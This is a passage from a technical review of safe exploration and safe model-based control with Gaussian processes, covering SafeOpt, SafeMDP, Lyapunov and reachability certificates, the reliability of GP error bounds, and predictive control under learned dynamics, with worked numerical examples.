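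β = B + (R/s)√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

With R = s = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and one observation, the added term is √(ln 101 + 5.99), or 3.26. If B is 1, β is 4.26 and the certified interval extends only 0.21 to each side. If B is 10, β is 13.3 and the agent can certify nothing. B is hard to know, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that these bounds hold in practice.

### SafeOpt: expanding a safe set

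Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned such bounds into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting of something, such as a controller's parameters or the electrodes in a therapy, without trying a setting whose score f(x) is below a threshold h. The user supplies a finite list of settings, at least one that is known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance. Each round has five steps:

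1. For every setting, SafeOpt computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) and intersects it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so that it never widens. Call its lower end ℓ(x) and its upper end u(x).
2. It certifies a new setting x′ if some certified setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. It lists the expanders, the certified settings where a score as high as u(x) would allow it to certify at least one more setting.
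4. It lists the possible maximisers, the certified settings whose u(x) is at least as high as the best ℓ among all certified settings.
5. It tries the expander or maximiser with the widest interval and updates the GP.

In the one-observation example with β = 2, the lower end at x = 0 is 0.79. With L = 1, SafeOpt would certify settings up to 0.79 away, and with L = 2 only up to 0.40. Sui and colleagues note that x′ can instead be certified directly when ℓ(x′) ≥ h, which gives the 0.46 in the table. Many implementations use only this rule because it doesn't require knowing L.

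With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach. SafeOpt will not find any better setting that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones if it cannot certify a way across.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions, film ratings and data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad electrode settings are often painful. A standard GP search without a safety rule soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of what it could reach. A simpler method, which always tried the certified setting with the highest upper bound, was about as safe. But on the random functions it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it did not test low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, which SafeOpt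 tests as expanders.

### Exploring without getting trapped

SafeOpt can try any certified setting next, but a robot has to travel between states, and it may enter a safe state that has no safe exit. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the method to such problems. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Before it adds a state to the set it may visit, it checks three conditions:

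- The state's safety score is above the threshold, according to the lower end of the error bar.
- The agent can reach the state in one step from the current set.
- The agent can get back to the current set through states it has certified, in however many steps that takes.

SafeMDP then picks the most uncertain expander in this set, takes the shortest safe path to it, and measures the safety score there. The guarantee resembles SafeOpt's. With high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy.

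Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on a real height map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety limit at 25°. The map included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A version without expanders was safe but explored only a small part of the area. To explore faster, Turchetta and colleagues replaced the theorem's β with a small constant, intended to give safety in each round but not over the whole run.

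### Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

The rover's dynamics were known. When the dynamics are unknown, the GP has to model the next state, and safety depends on what happens over many steps. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi et al., 2016) addresses this problem for a fixed controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig et al., 2017) extends the approach to a policy that changes during learning. Both papers certify a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system converges to a goal state without leaving the set.

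The proof uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good choice. Write F(x, u) for the true next state after action u in state x. The Lyapunov condition is:

v(F(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every state x with v(x) ≤ c, except the goal

If it holds, v falls at every step, so the state can never leave the set where v ≤ c and eventually settles at the goal. The condition involves only one step, which avoids the compounding errors of long rollouts, but it has to hold throughout the set.

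A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point they require:

v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_v βσ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ τ

Here L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, and L_Δ bounds how fast the difference between the two sides of the Lyapunov condition can change between grid points. The left side is the highest value v could have after one step, given the error bars.

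For example, suppose a car is x metres from the middle of its lane, with v(x) = x² and a policy that halves x at each step. At x = 0.8, the model predicts that x will be 0.4 after the next step. If the error bar βσ is 0.1 and L_v is 2, then v after the step is at most 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36, down from 0.64. To pass, the state needs this bound to be below v(x) − L_Δτ. With L_Δ = 5 and τ = 0.01, that limit is 0.59, so the state passes. With a coarser grid of τ = 0.06, the limit is 0.34 and the same state fails. At x = 0.1, v is only 0.01, so the same error bar is too wide for the state to pass on any grid. The method therefore assumes that the initial policy is known to be safe in a small region around the goal.

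The learning algorithm improves the policy using the GP's mean prediction, with a penalty for failing the worst-case condition. It then finds the largest c for which every grid point meets that condition. It picks the most uncertain state-action pair among those whose worst-case next state remains in the certified region, drives the system to that state, takes the action and records the result. If an update shrinks the region, the agent can go back to the previous policy.

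Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this by balancing a simulated pendulum upright with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, the certified region was larger and the neural network policy performed much better. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the certified region stayed inside the true safe region. This is encouraging, but the pendulum has only two state variables, and the experiment fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. With this value, the condition holds with high probability at each state separately, which is weaker than the theorem's guarantee for all states together.

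### Planning against the worst disturbance

A Lyapunov function certifies convergence to a goal, but many tasks require only that the system avoid certain states. Reachability analysis computes the states from which this is possible. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu et al., 2014) combined it with GPs, and *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) developed the combined approach further.

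The method starts from an approximate model of the system and represents everything the model omits as an unknown, state-dependent disturbance d(x). A GP learns this disturbance from data, and its error bars give a range of possible values at each state. The method then treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from failure while an adversary picks the worst disturbance within the range. The safe set contains all states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the adversary picks. Computing this set requires solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the solution is approximate in practice.

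For the car approaching a wall, the unknown part is its braking rate. If the error bar runs from 4 to 6 m/s², the adversary picks 4, so at 20 m/s the boundary of the safe set is again 50 m from the wall. If more data narrow the error bar to 4.6 to 5.4 m/s², the boundary moves to 43.5 m from the wall. The learning algorithm can take any action inside the safe set, and the safety controller takes over only at the boundary.

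Fisac and colleagues also have the system check its model as it runs. If the measured disturbance is well inside the predicted range, the model will remain valid for at least a short time:

Δt = (distance to the edge of the range) / ((L_d + L_D) · C)

L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and its predicted range can change from state to state, and C limits how fast the state can change. Suppose the disturbance depends only on a vehicle's height and is currently 0.5 m/s² from the nearest edge of its predicted range. If L_d + L_D is 1 m/s² per metre and the vehicle moves at most 2 m/s, the disturbance will stay within its predicted range for at least another 0.25 seconds. When unexpected observations reduce confidence in the model, the safety controller takes over before the vehicle reaches the boundary of the computed safe set.

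In the experiment, a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. It did so without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. The researchers then switched on a fan, creating a disturbance the drone had not encountered before. With the online check, the drone retreated from the region where its model had failed. Without the check, the same disturbance could make it hit the ground, even under a policy designed for the worst case. The check doesn't correct a wrong model, and the retreat was safe because the model still worked well enough in the region the drone retreated to.

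### Practical limits

Most of these methods need a grid or a finite list of candidates. With 100 grid points per state variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 points, but a drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both reachability analysis and GPs scale poorly with dimension, and they keep their examples small. For problems like SafeOpt's, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids the grid by using the GP directly to choose the most informative safe setting from a continuous range. It also does not need a Lipschitz constant.

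The standard GP computation also grows with the cube of the number of observations, because it inverts a matrix with one row and one column per observation. A robot that records 60 observations a second collects 3,600 in a minute and 36,000 in ten minutes, so ten minutes of data require 1,000 times as much computation as one minute.

When SafeOpt tunes a controller, each score summarises a whole episode. As Berkenkamp and colleagues note, this means someone must reset the system between trials, and the resulting policy suits only the task it was tuned for. SafeMDP and the Lyapunov method avoid resets by ensuring the agent can return by itself.

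Each method needs different prior knowledge to begin. SafeOpt needs a safe setting, SafeMDP a set of safe states that the agent can travel between, and the Lyapunov method a policy that works near the goal. The reachability method needs an approximate model and an initial bound on its errors. An engineer can usually get these from basic physics for a pendulum or a small drone, but they are much harder to get for a robot that has to handle unfamiliar objects.

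## Do Gaussian-process error bounds hold in practice?

SafeOpt and its variants are guaranteed to be safe only if the multiplier β is as large as the theory requires. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every implementation of these algorithms replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb. The Mars rover simulation used 2, and other groups chose 3 or 4. An algorithm may still work well with such a value, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

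Researchers used a constant β because the theoretical error bars are often so wide that the algorithm cannot certify anything new. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, add that a constant does not account for the growth of the theoretical β as data accumulate, and that nobody knows how to derive a constant from the properties of a real system.

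### How often the bars fail

Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 under favourable conditions. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10, and gave the GP the same squared-exponential kernel they had used to build the functions. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the GP's mean. On average, at least part of the function lay outside this range in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

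The standard deviation around that average was 3,882, close to the maximum possible value of about 4,450. This suggests that the error bars failed on nearly every data set for some functions and on almost none for others. The observations came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the bars were checked from −2 to 2. Far from its data, this GP predicts 0 ± 2 whatever it has observed, so a function that rises above 2 there falls outside the bars on every data set. The test is harsh, but a safety algorithm relies on its error bars beyond the data when it decides where to go next.

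A 95% Bayesian credible band is not enough for safety, because its coverage is an average over functions drawn from the GP. The band could fail on every data set for one function in twenty and never fail for the rest. A frequentist bound must hold with high probability for each fixed function. With the usual kernels, a function drawn from the GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, so the frequentist theorem does not cover it.

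An error bound can fail without causing an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with 20 trials per run. Performance in the table is the score of the setting the algorithm selected as best, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the true optimum is 100%.

| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
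|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO (explained below) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

In the three rows with a value of B, the algorithm computes β from its data using the formula in the previous section. Fiedler and colleagues call this version Real-β-SafeOpt. It relies on an observation in the 2021 paper that a controller needs the error bars only after the data have been collected. With the correct norm, there were no violations in a million runs, which is consistent with the theorem. But the algorithm never started in 30% of those runs, even though it had the exact norm, which no real user would know. Fiedler and colleagues say the computed bars are often not much wider than the usual heuristics,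 but this can only be true for functions with a small norm, because β is never smaller than B.

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs across functions was below the user's 1% limit. But the theorem's 1% bound applies to each function separately, and on the worst function 13% of runs were unsafe.

Researchers have also used SafeOpt with a heuristic β to tune real robots successfully. Fiedler and colleagues take this to mean that in practice such algorithms behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard constraint. Caution is good enough if a crash only ends an experiment, but not if the first crash destroys the robot and leaves no chance to find a better β by trial and error.

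### Why the bound B is hard to find

An engineer may know a motor's top speed or a sensor's accuracy, but the RKHS norm is a different sort of quantity. For a function built as a weighted sum of kernels, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), it is:

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed this formula and the other known formulas for the norm and found none that gives a number from realistic prior knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) tells control engineers that nobody can currently bound the norm reliably from ordinary engineering knowledge.

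Measurements of a function give only a lower limit on its RKHS norm. For example, if the kernel is squared-exponential with length scale 1 and the function takes the values 1 and −1 at two inputs, the norm is at least 2.25 when the inputs are 1 apart and at least 20 when they are 0.1 apart. No finite set of measurements gives an upper limit, because the function could have a narrow spike between the measured inputs.

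If B is too small, the error bars can miss the function. In the earlier example, with a single observed score of 1 at x = 0, the agent with B = 1 certified the interval within 0.21 of that point. A function with a norm of 6 can pass through the same observation and fall to −0.25 at the edge of that interval, below the threshold of 0. If B is too large, the agent cannot explore. In the table, doubling the correct B kept two-thirds of the runs from starting. In an example from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), SafeOpt could not certify any setting when B was five times the true norm.

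Some of this sensitivity comes from computing the bars as β times σ. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) instead uses convex optimisation to find the tightest limits consistent with the data, a norm bound B and a hard bound on the noise. In one test with high noise, doubling B widened these limits by only 20%, from 20.3 to 24.4, while the GP bars widened from 1,090 to 2,158. Doubling the assumed noise bound widened the optimised limits by 79%. An engineer using this method can therefore set B generously but needs to know the noise well.

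### When the kernel is wrong

The norm depends on the kernel, so a value of B that is valid for one kernel may be too small for another. For example, the function exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1. The norm rises to 1.89 at a length scale of 1.4 and becomes infinite at √2 (about 1.41), where no value of B is valid. A length scale that is too short is less dangerous, because the norm is still only 1.89 at 0.2. However, the error bars then widen much sooner away from the data, so the agent explores more slowly.

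Fiedler and colleagues tested a similar error with Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. For these kernels, a wrong length scale changes the norm but never makes it infinite. When the assumed length scale was four times too long, they report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, because the worst function's rate cannot be lower than the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%. When they kept the correct length scale but used a squared-exponential kernel for functions built with a Matérn kernel, exploration did not visibly change. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

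In practice, users often choose the length by fitting it to the same data. The theorems assume a correct kernel fixed in advance, so they do not cover this. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) partly solves the problem by computing a confidence region for the length and similar settings, then deriving error bars that account for the uncertainty in them. These error bars did better than those of standard GPs in regression benchmarks and improved results in a control problem, but the method works only for certain kernels.

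### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B at all. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of measurement errors. If a trial at x gives a measured score y, the true score there is at least y − E. LoSBO therefore certifies a new setting x′ if:

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h

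The method still uses the GP to choose which certified setting to try next, but not to certify settings. A wrong kernel or a poorly chosen β can therefore lead to wasted trials but not unsafe ones. If L and E are correct, this safety guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

In the example with one observation and a threshold of 0, let the noise limit E be 0.3. LoSBO then certifies 0.7 to each side if L is 1, and 0.07 if L is 10. The GP bars certified 0.21 for B = 1 and nothing for B = 10. These intervals are directly comparable because, with this kernel, a function of norm B never has a slope above B. Anyone who knows B therefore also knows a valid L, but knowing L is not enough to find a valid B. However, the noise limit is a stronger assumption than the earlier one about noise. Normally distributed noise has no hard limit, and with a standard deviation of 0.1, about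 one measurement in 740 would be more than 0.3 too high.

LoSBO had no violations in the experiments and found better settings than SafeOpt did when given the correct B. But Fiedler and colleagues set L 10% above the true function's steepest slope, and they knew the exact noise limit. They tested wrong kernels and length scales but not a wrong L, and an L that is too low removes the guarantee, as a B that is too low does for SafeOpt. SafeOpt is also proven to eventually find the best setting it can safely reach, and LoSBO has no such proof.

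Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Estimating L from trials is also circular, because those trials must already be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe reply that an engineer can often derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, and should judge case by case.

In controller tuning, a small change in a parameter can change the score a lot. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a factor a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 if a is 0.9999, and has grown to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. A score based on that deviation changes sharply near a = 1. An L large enough to cover that change would limit LoSBO to tiny steps even where the score is nearly flat. The RKHS norm has the same problem, so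 Tokmak and colleagues estimate it separately in small regions around the trials.

### Estimating the norm from data

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) made the first of these estimates with a probabilistic guarantee. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the observations and calculates the norm of each. It requires B to be at least the average norm plus a margin for the limited number of functions. In three toy examples with a true norm of 1, this minimum fell from 5.71 after 5 observations to 1.71 after 50. The guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true one. Tokmak et al. acknowledge that some functions violate this assumption, especially when the true norm is very large and there are few observations.

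The 2025 version sorts the norms, discards some of the largest and uses the largest that remains. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80 norms. Tokmak and colleagues used it to adjust trained policies in six simulated tasks after changing the environment, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander. It improved the reward in every task without violating the limit. SafeOpt often violated the limit with a small B, and mostly explored too little or stopped early with a large B. The new algorithm also tuned a controller for a real pendulum in 30 safe trials.

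These results are better than the theory guarantees. The settings allow a 10% chance that the norm estimate is too low and a 1% chance that the error bars fail even when it isn't, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. In a separate test, the estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 functions, but the researchers had built those functions from random coefficients, much like the functions the algorithm generates for comparison.

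That resemblance is also the central assumption, since the norm of the true function must be a draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The true function is fixed, so Tokmak and colleagues concede that this is essentially a Bayesian setting. The user now has to guess a distribution instead of B. This is still an improvement, because the estimate, unlike a guessed B, changes with the data.

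*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) states that no earlier method for estimating the RKHS norm was both reliable and theoretically well founded. Its method measures the function on finer and finer sets of points. For each set, it calculates the norm of the smoothest function through the points, which is a lower bound on the true norm, and it then extrapolates from these values. For example, if the squared norm is 80, then 95, then 98.75 as the spacing halves each time, the second increase is a quarter of the first. Continuing that pattern gives a squared norm of about 100, so the estimated norm is about 10.

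The theory behind this extrapolation assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it covers Matérn kernels but not the squared-exponential kernel. The method also needs noise-free measurements that can be taken safely anywhere in the range. It therefore suits a function that a computer can evaluate, such as the output of a slow controller that an engineer wants to approximate with a fast one, but it cannot be used on a robot that needs B before it can move safely.

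### From a single function to learned dynamics

Each SafeOpt trial measures a whole episode on the real system, so no prediction feeds into another. A learned dynamics model needs valid error bars at every step of a rollout. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe found that control researchers commonly use a constant β for these models too.

Each coordinate of the next state has its own GP, so a drone with 12 state variables needs 12 valid norm bounds. If any one of them is too low, the plausible set may not contain the true dynamics. Dividing the allowed failure probability δ among the 12 GPs is a smaller problem, because it increases β only slightly.

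Wide error bars are a bigger problem in a rollout than in a single prediction. With a one-step error of 1 cm and L = 1.1, the car with 30 cm to spare on each side of its lane can plan 14 steps ahead. If 1 cm corresponds to β = 2 and the valid β is 10, the one-step error becomes 5 cm and the car can plan only 4 steps ahead. An engineer who wants a useful plan therefore has an even stronger reason to choose a small β.

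The replies to Fiedler and colleagues' critique apply only partly to model-based reinforcement learning. An agent observes the dynamics at every step, so it has far more data for estimating a norm than SafeOpt, which gets one score per episode. But these data lie along the paths the agent has taken, and Wenzel and colleagues' method needs points spread evenly over the whole range.

A Lipschitz constant for the dynamics is often easier to justify from physics, but the error bound it gives shrinks only in proportion to the distance from the nearest observation. With L = 1, guaranteeing a prediction to within 0.01 requires an earlier observation within a distance of 0.01, measured across all state variables and actions. That is feasible for one variable but not for a drone with 12 state variables and four rotors. GP error bars can be much narrower with the same data, but only because the kernel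 assumes that the dynamics are smooth between observations.

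## How does predictive control enforce constraints with a learned model?

An error bar on the learned dynamics covers a single step, but stopping a car or changing lanes takes many. Model predictive control (MPC) propagates the error bars through a plan of several steps and accepts the plan only if the system stays within its limits throughout. The plan must also end in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely.

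### The planning problem

Write x for the state, u for the action and H for the number of steps in the plan. At every time step the agent solves:

maximise r(x₀, u₀) + r(x₁, u₁) + … + r(x_{H−1}, u_{H−1})

subject to:

- x₀ is the current state, and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) at every step
- x_i ∈ X, the allowed states, at every step
- u_i ∈ U, the allowed actions, at every step
- x_H ∈ X_f, the terminal set

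Inside the terminal set, a known backup controller can keep the system in the set, and therefore within X, for as long as necessary. If the car approaching a wall has brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s², the terminal set can contain every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/8, where v is the car's speed. The backup controller is full braking. A plan that ends with the car moving at 20 m/s must therefore end at least 50 m from the wall.

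Suppose the agent has a plan u₀, …, u_{H−1} that meets all the constraints and leads through the states x₁, …, x_H. It applies u₀ and arrives at x₁. It can then build a new plan from the remaining actions u₁, …, u_{H−1}, followed by one action of the backup controller. The remaining actions lead through x₂, …, x_H, which the agent has already checked, and the backup action keeps the system in X_f. The new plan therefore meets all the constraints. The same argument applies at every step, so an agent that starts with a feasible plan always has one. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

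The proof requires that the backup controller work on the real system throughout the terminal set and that the real system arrive exactly at the predicted x₁. A learned model cannot meet the second requirement. The agent can instead require its plan to satisfy the constraints under all dynamics in the plausible set. If that set contains the true dynamics, the rest of the old plan still leads safely to X_f, wherever the first action takes the system within the predicted range.

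However, the planner recalculates its approximate predictions from the new state, and these may not certify the old plan as safe. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) therefore has the agent store its last feasible plan. If the planner finds no new one, the agent carries out the rest of the stored plan and then switches to the backup controller.

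### Carrying the error bars forward

Let x be a car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% per step if the car does not correct it:

x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t + g(x_t)

The model predicts that the unknown part g is zero, with an error bar of ±0.1. The car starts at x = 0, and the controller plans to apply u = 0 twice. After one step the car can be anywhere within ±0.1. After two steps the largest deviation is 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.22. If u stays at 0 for ten steps, the largest deviation is 2.6 m, enough to leave a typical lane.

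This calculation assumes that the car does not react to what it observes along the way. Suppose the plan instead includes the correction u = −0.7x, so that a deviation shrinks by half at each step. The largest deviation is still 0.1 after one step, but after two it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15, and it never exceeds 0.2. The car must keep 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 units of steering in reserve for this correction.

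With several state variables, Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids instead of intervals. At each step they push the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the model, then enlarge it to cover the GP's error bar and the linearization error. The GP gives its error bar only at the centre of the ellipsoid, so they add the largest possible change in g between the centre and the edge. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3, the deviation of 0.22 in the example becomes 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.25. The exact result is usually not an ellipsoid, so they enclose it in one, which adds more width at every step.

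Koller and colleagues tested their algorithm, SafeMPC, on a simulated pendulum much like the one in Berkenkamp and colleagues' Lyapunov experiment, with the same kinds of error in the initial model. The agent began with 25 observations from the terminal set and chose further ones to learn as much as possible, provided that it could always plan a way back. With a horizon of one step, it could barely leave the terminal set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best. At five, the predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that few plans fitted inside the terminal set. These tests used β = 2 instead of the theoretical value, so the safety proof did not cover them.

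A four-step plan is too short for most tasks. Koller and colleagues therefore let the agent make a second, longer plan for performance, using a prediction that takes less computation but has no guarantees. The two plans must share only their first action. In a test without resets, the second plan improved exploration at every horizon except the one-step horizon.

### Approximating the uncertainty with a normal distribution

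The ellipsoids are calculated as if every error were as harmful as possible. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, instead approximate each future state by a normal distribution and calculate its mean and variance from those of the previous state. They state that this gives up strict guarantees in exchange for speed.

If the error bar of ±0.1 in the lane example is two standard deviations, then σ = 0.05. Without feedback, the variance after two steps is 1.2² × 0.05² + 0.05², so the standard deviation is 0.078. Two standard deviations are then 0.16 m, compared with 0.22 m for the worst case. After ten steps, the two figures are 0.92 m and 2.6 m.

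The normal approximation gives a smaller range because it treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, so they partly cancel. But epistemic errors often persist from one step to the next. If a steady crosswind makes g equal to 0.1 everywhere, the car will be 2.6 m off after ten steps, even though g stays within its error bar.

The controller turns the predicted distribution into a safety margin. To satisfy x ≤ b with probability p at a given step, it requires:

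mean of x ≤ b − z_p × (standard deviation of x)

Here a normal variable stays less than z_p standard deviations above its mean with probability p. For a probability of 97.7%, z_p is 2, so with a limit of 1 m the mean can be at most 0.84 m after two steps and 0.08 m after ten.

Hewing and colleagues tested this method on a real miniature race car that replanned every 20 milliseconds, looking 0.6 seconds ahead. The car first drove 20 laps with a rough physical model and lightly hit the edge of the track several times. The researchers then trained a GP on 325 data points from these laps to correct the model's errors, and the car drove another 20 laps.

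| | Physical model only | With the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

With the GP, the car drove more consistently and nearly all of its recurring errors disappeared. The experiment shows that GP-based planning can run on fast hardware, but it is weak evidence for the safety margin. The GP controller had both a better model and a margin, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The margin was also small, at one standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, and applied only to the first 20 of the 30 steps. For a two-dimensional normal distribution, the one-standard-deviation ellipse contains the true position only 39% of the time, though many errors outside it would not take the car off the track. The controller also planned without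 feedback and without a terminal set.

### Safety at each step and over a whole trajectory

A chance constraint at each step limits the risk of a violation at that step, but the risk over the whole plan can be higher. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, Hewing and colleagues allowed a 2.28% chance of violating each constraint at each of 35 planned steps. Under that limit, the chance of violating a given constraint at least once during the plan could be 2.28% if violations at different steps always occurred together, or 55% if they were independent.

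The race car makes about 500 decisions in a ten-second lap. To keep the chance of an accident below 1% per lap without assuming anything about how the risks are related, a designer would have to limit the chance to 0.002% per decision. The margin would then be 4.1 standard deviations instead of 2. The result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution this far from the mean, and that assumption is only an approximation here.

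Koller and colleagues' guarantee covers the entire run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere, and then every step is safe. The risk does not grow with the length of the run, because the safety of every step depends on the same error bars being valid. If they are invalid, the agent may violate its constraints repeatedly.

### Planning over sampled dynamics

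Ellipsoids can also be too cautious because they let the unknown dynamics change from step to step. Suppose a car's steering moves it sideways by b metres per unit of steering, where b is fixed but could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The planner considers steering one unit left and then one unit right, which returns the car to its starting sideways position whatever b is. But if the planner assumes the worst b separately at each step, it predicts that the car could end up anywhere within 0.4 m of that position on either side.

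To avoid this, *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) draws complete functions from the GP. Each function is one possible version of the dynamics and stays the same over the whole plan. The planner looks for one sequence of actions that satisfies the constraints under all of them.

They compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum over 31 steps, using the same actions for each. As a reference, they simulated 200,000 functions drawn from the GP. Hewing and colleagues' method gave ranges that were much too narrow, while Koller and colleagues' ellipsoids grew exponentially and were much too wide. The range spanned by just 20 sampled functions came close to the reference. However, the range from a few samples usually leaves out some possibilities, which may include the true dynamics.

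How many samples does a guarantee need? Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one sampled function is within ε of the true dynamics everywhere if the number of samples N satisfies:

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^{−(C + φ(ε))})

The number C, computed from the data and the bound B on the RKHS norm, limits how far the true dynamics can be from the GP's mean. The term φ(ε) grows as the tolerance ε shrinks. The planner adds a margin around each sampled trajectory to cover ε and the noise. Unlike many sampling methods, this one does not assume that the true dynamics are a sample from the GP.

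With δ = 0.05, the formula requires 546 samples if C + φ(ε) is 5, and about 81,000 if it is 10. Before any data arrive, C equals B²/2, so for B = 10 it is 50 and the formula requires at least 2 × 10²² samples. With several unknown outputs, the exponents add together. Vignola and colleagues, who use a similar bound, acknowledge that it can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. As with the choice of β, the theorem does not cover the version that people can run.

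Sampling also complicates recursive feasibility. Suppose the car that steers left and then right has three sampled values of b, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and its terminal set extends 10 cm to either side of its starting point. The original plan works for all three values. If the true value is 1.2, the car is at 1.2 m after the first action. Steering one unit right would then bring it back to 0 if b is 1.2, but only to 0.4 m if b is 0.8. No fixed sequence of actions brings the car into the terminal set for all three values, so the planner finds no feasible plan.

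But the car's movement has just ruled out 0.8 and 1.0, which predicted positions of 0.8 m and 1.0 m. Prajapat and colleagues' 2025 method removes such falsified samples at every step, which restores the guarantee of a feasible plan. With noise, a sample within ε of the truth can miss the observed state by at most ε plus the largest possible noise, so the agent can safely discard any sample that misses by more.

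### Neural ensembles without a terminal set

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, applied worst-case planning to an ensemble of four or five neural networks. Their agent has to learn both the dynamics and which states are unsafe. At every time step it chooses an action as follows:

1. It samples 500 sequences of eight actions from a normal distribution.
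2. It runs each sequence through every network separately. The reward is the average over the networks. The cost at each step is 1 if any network predicts an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise.
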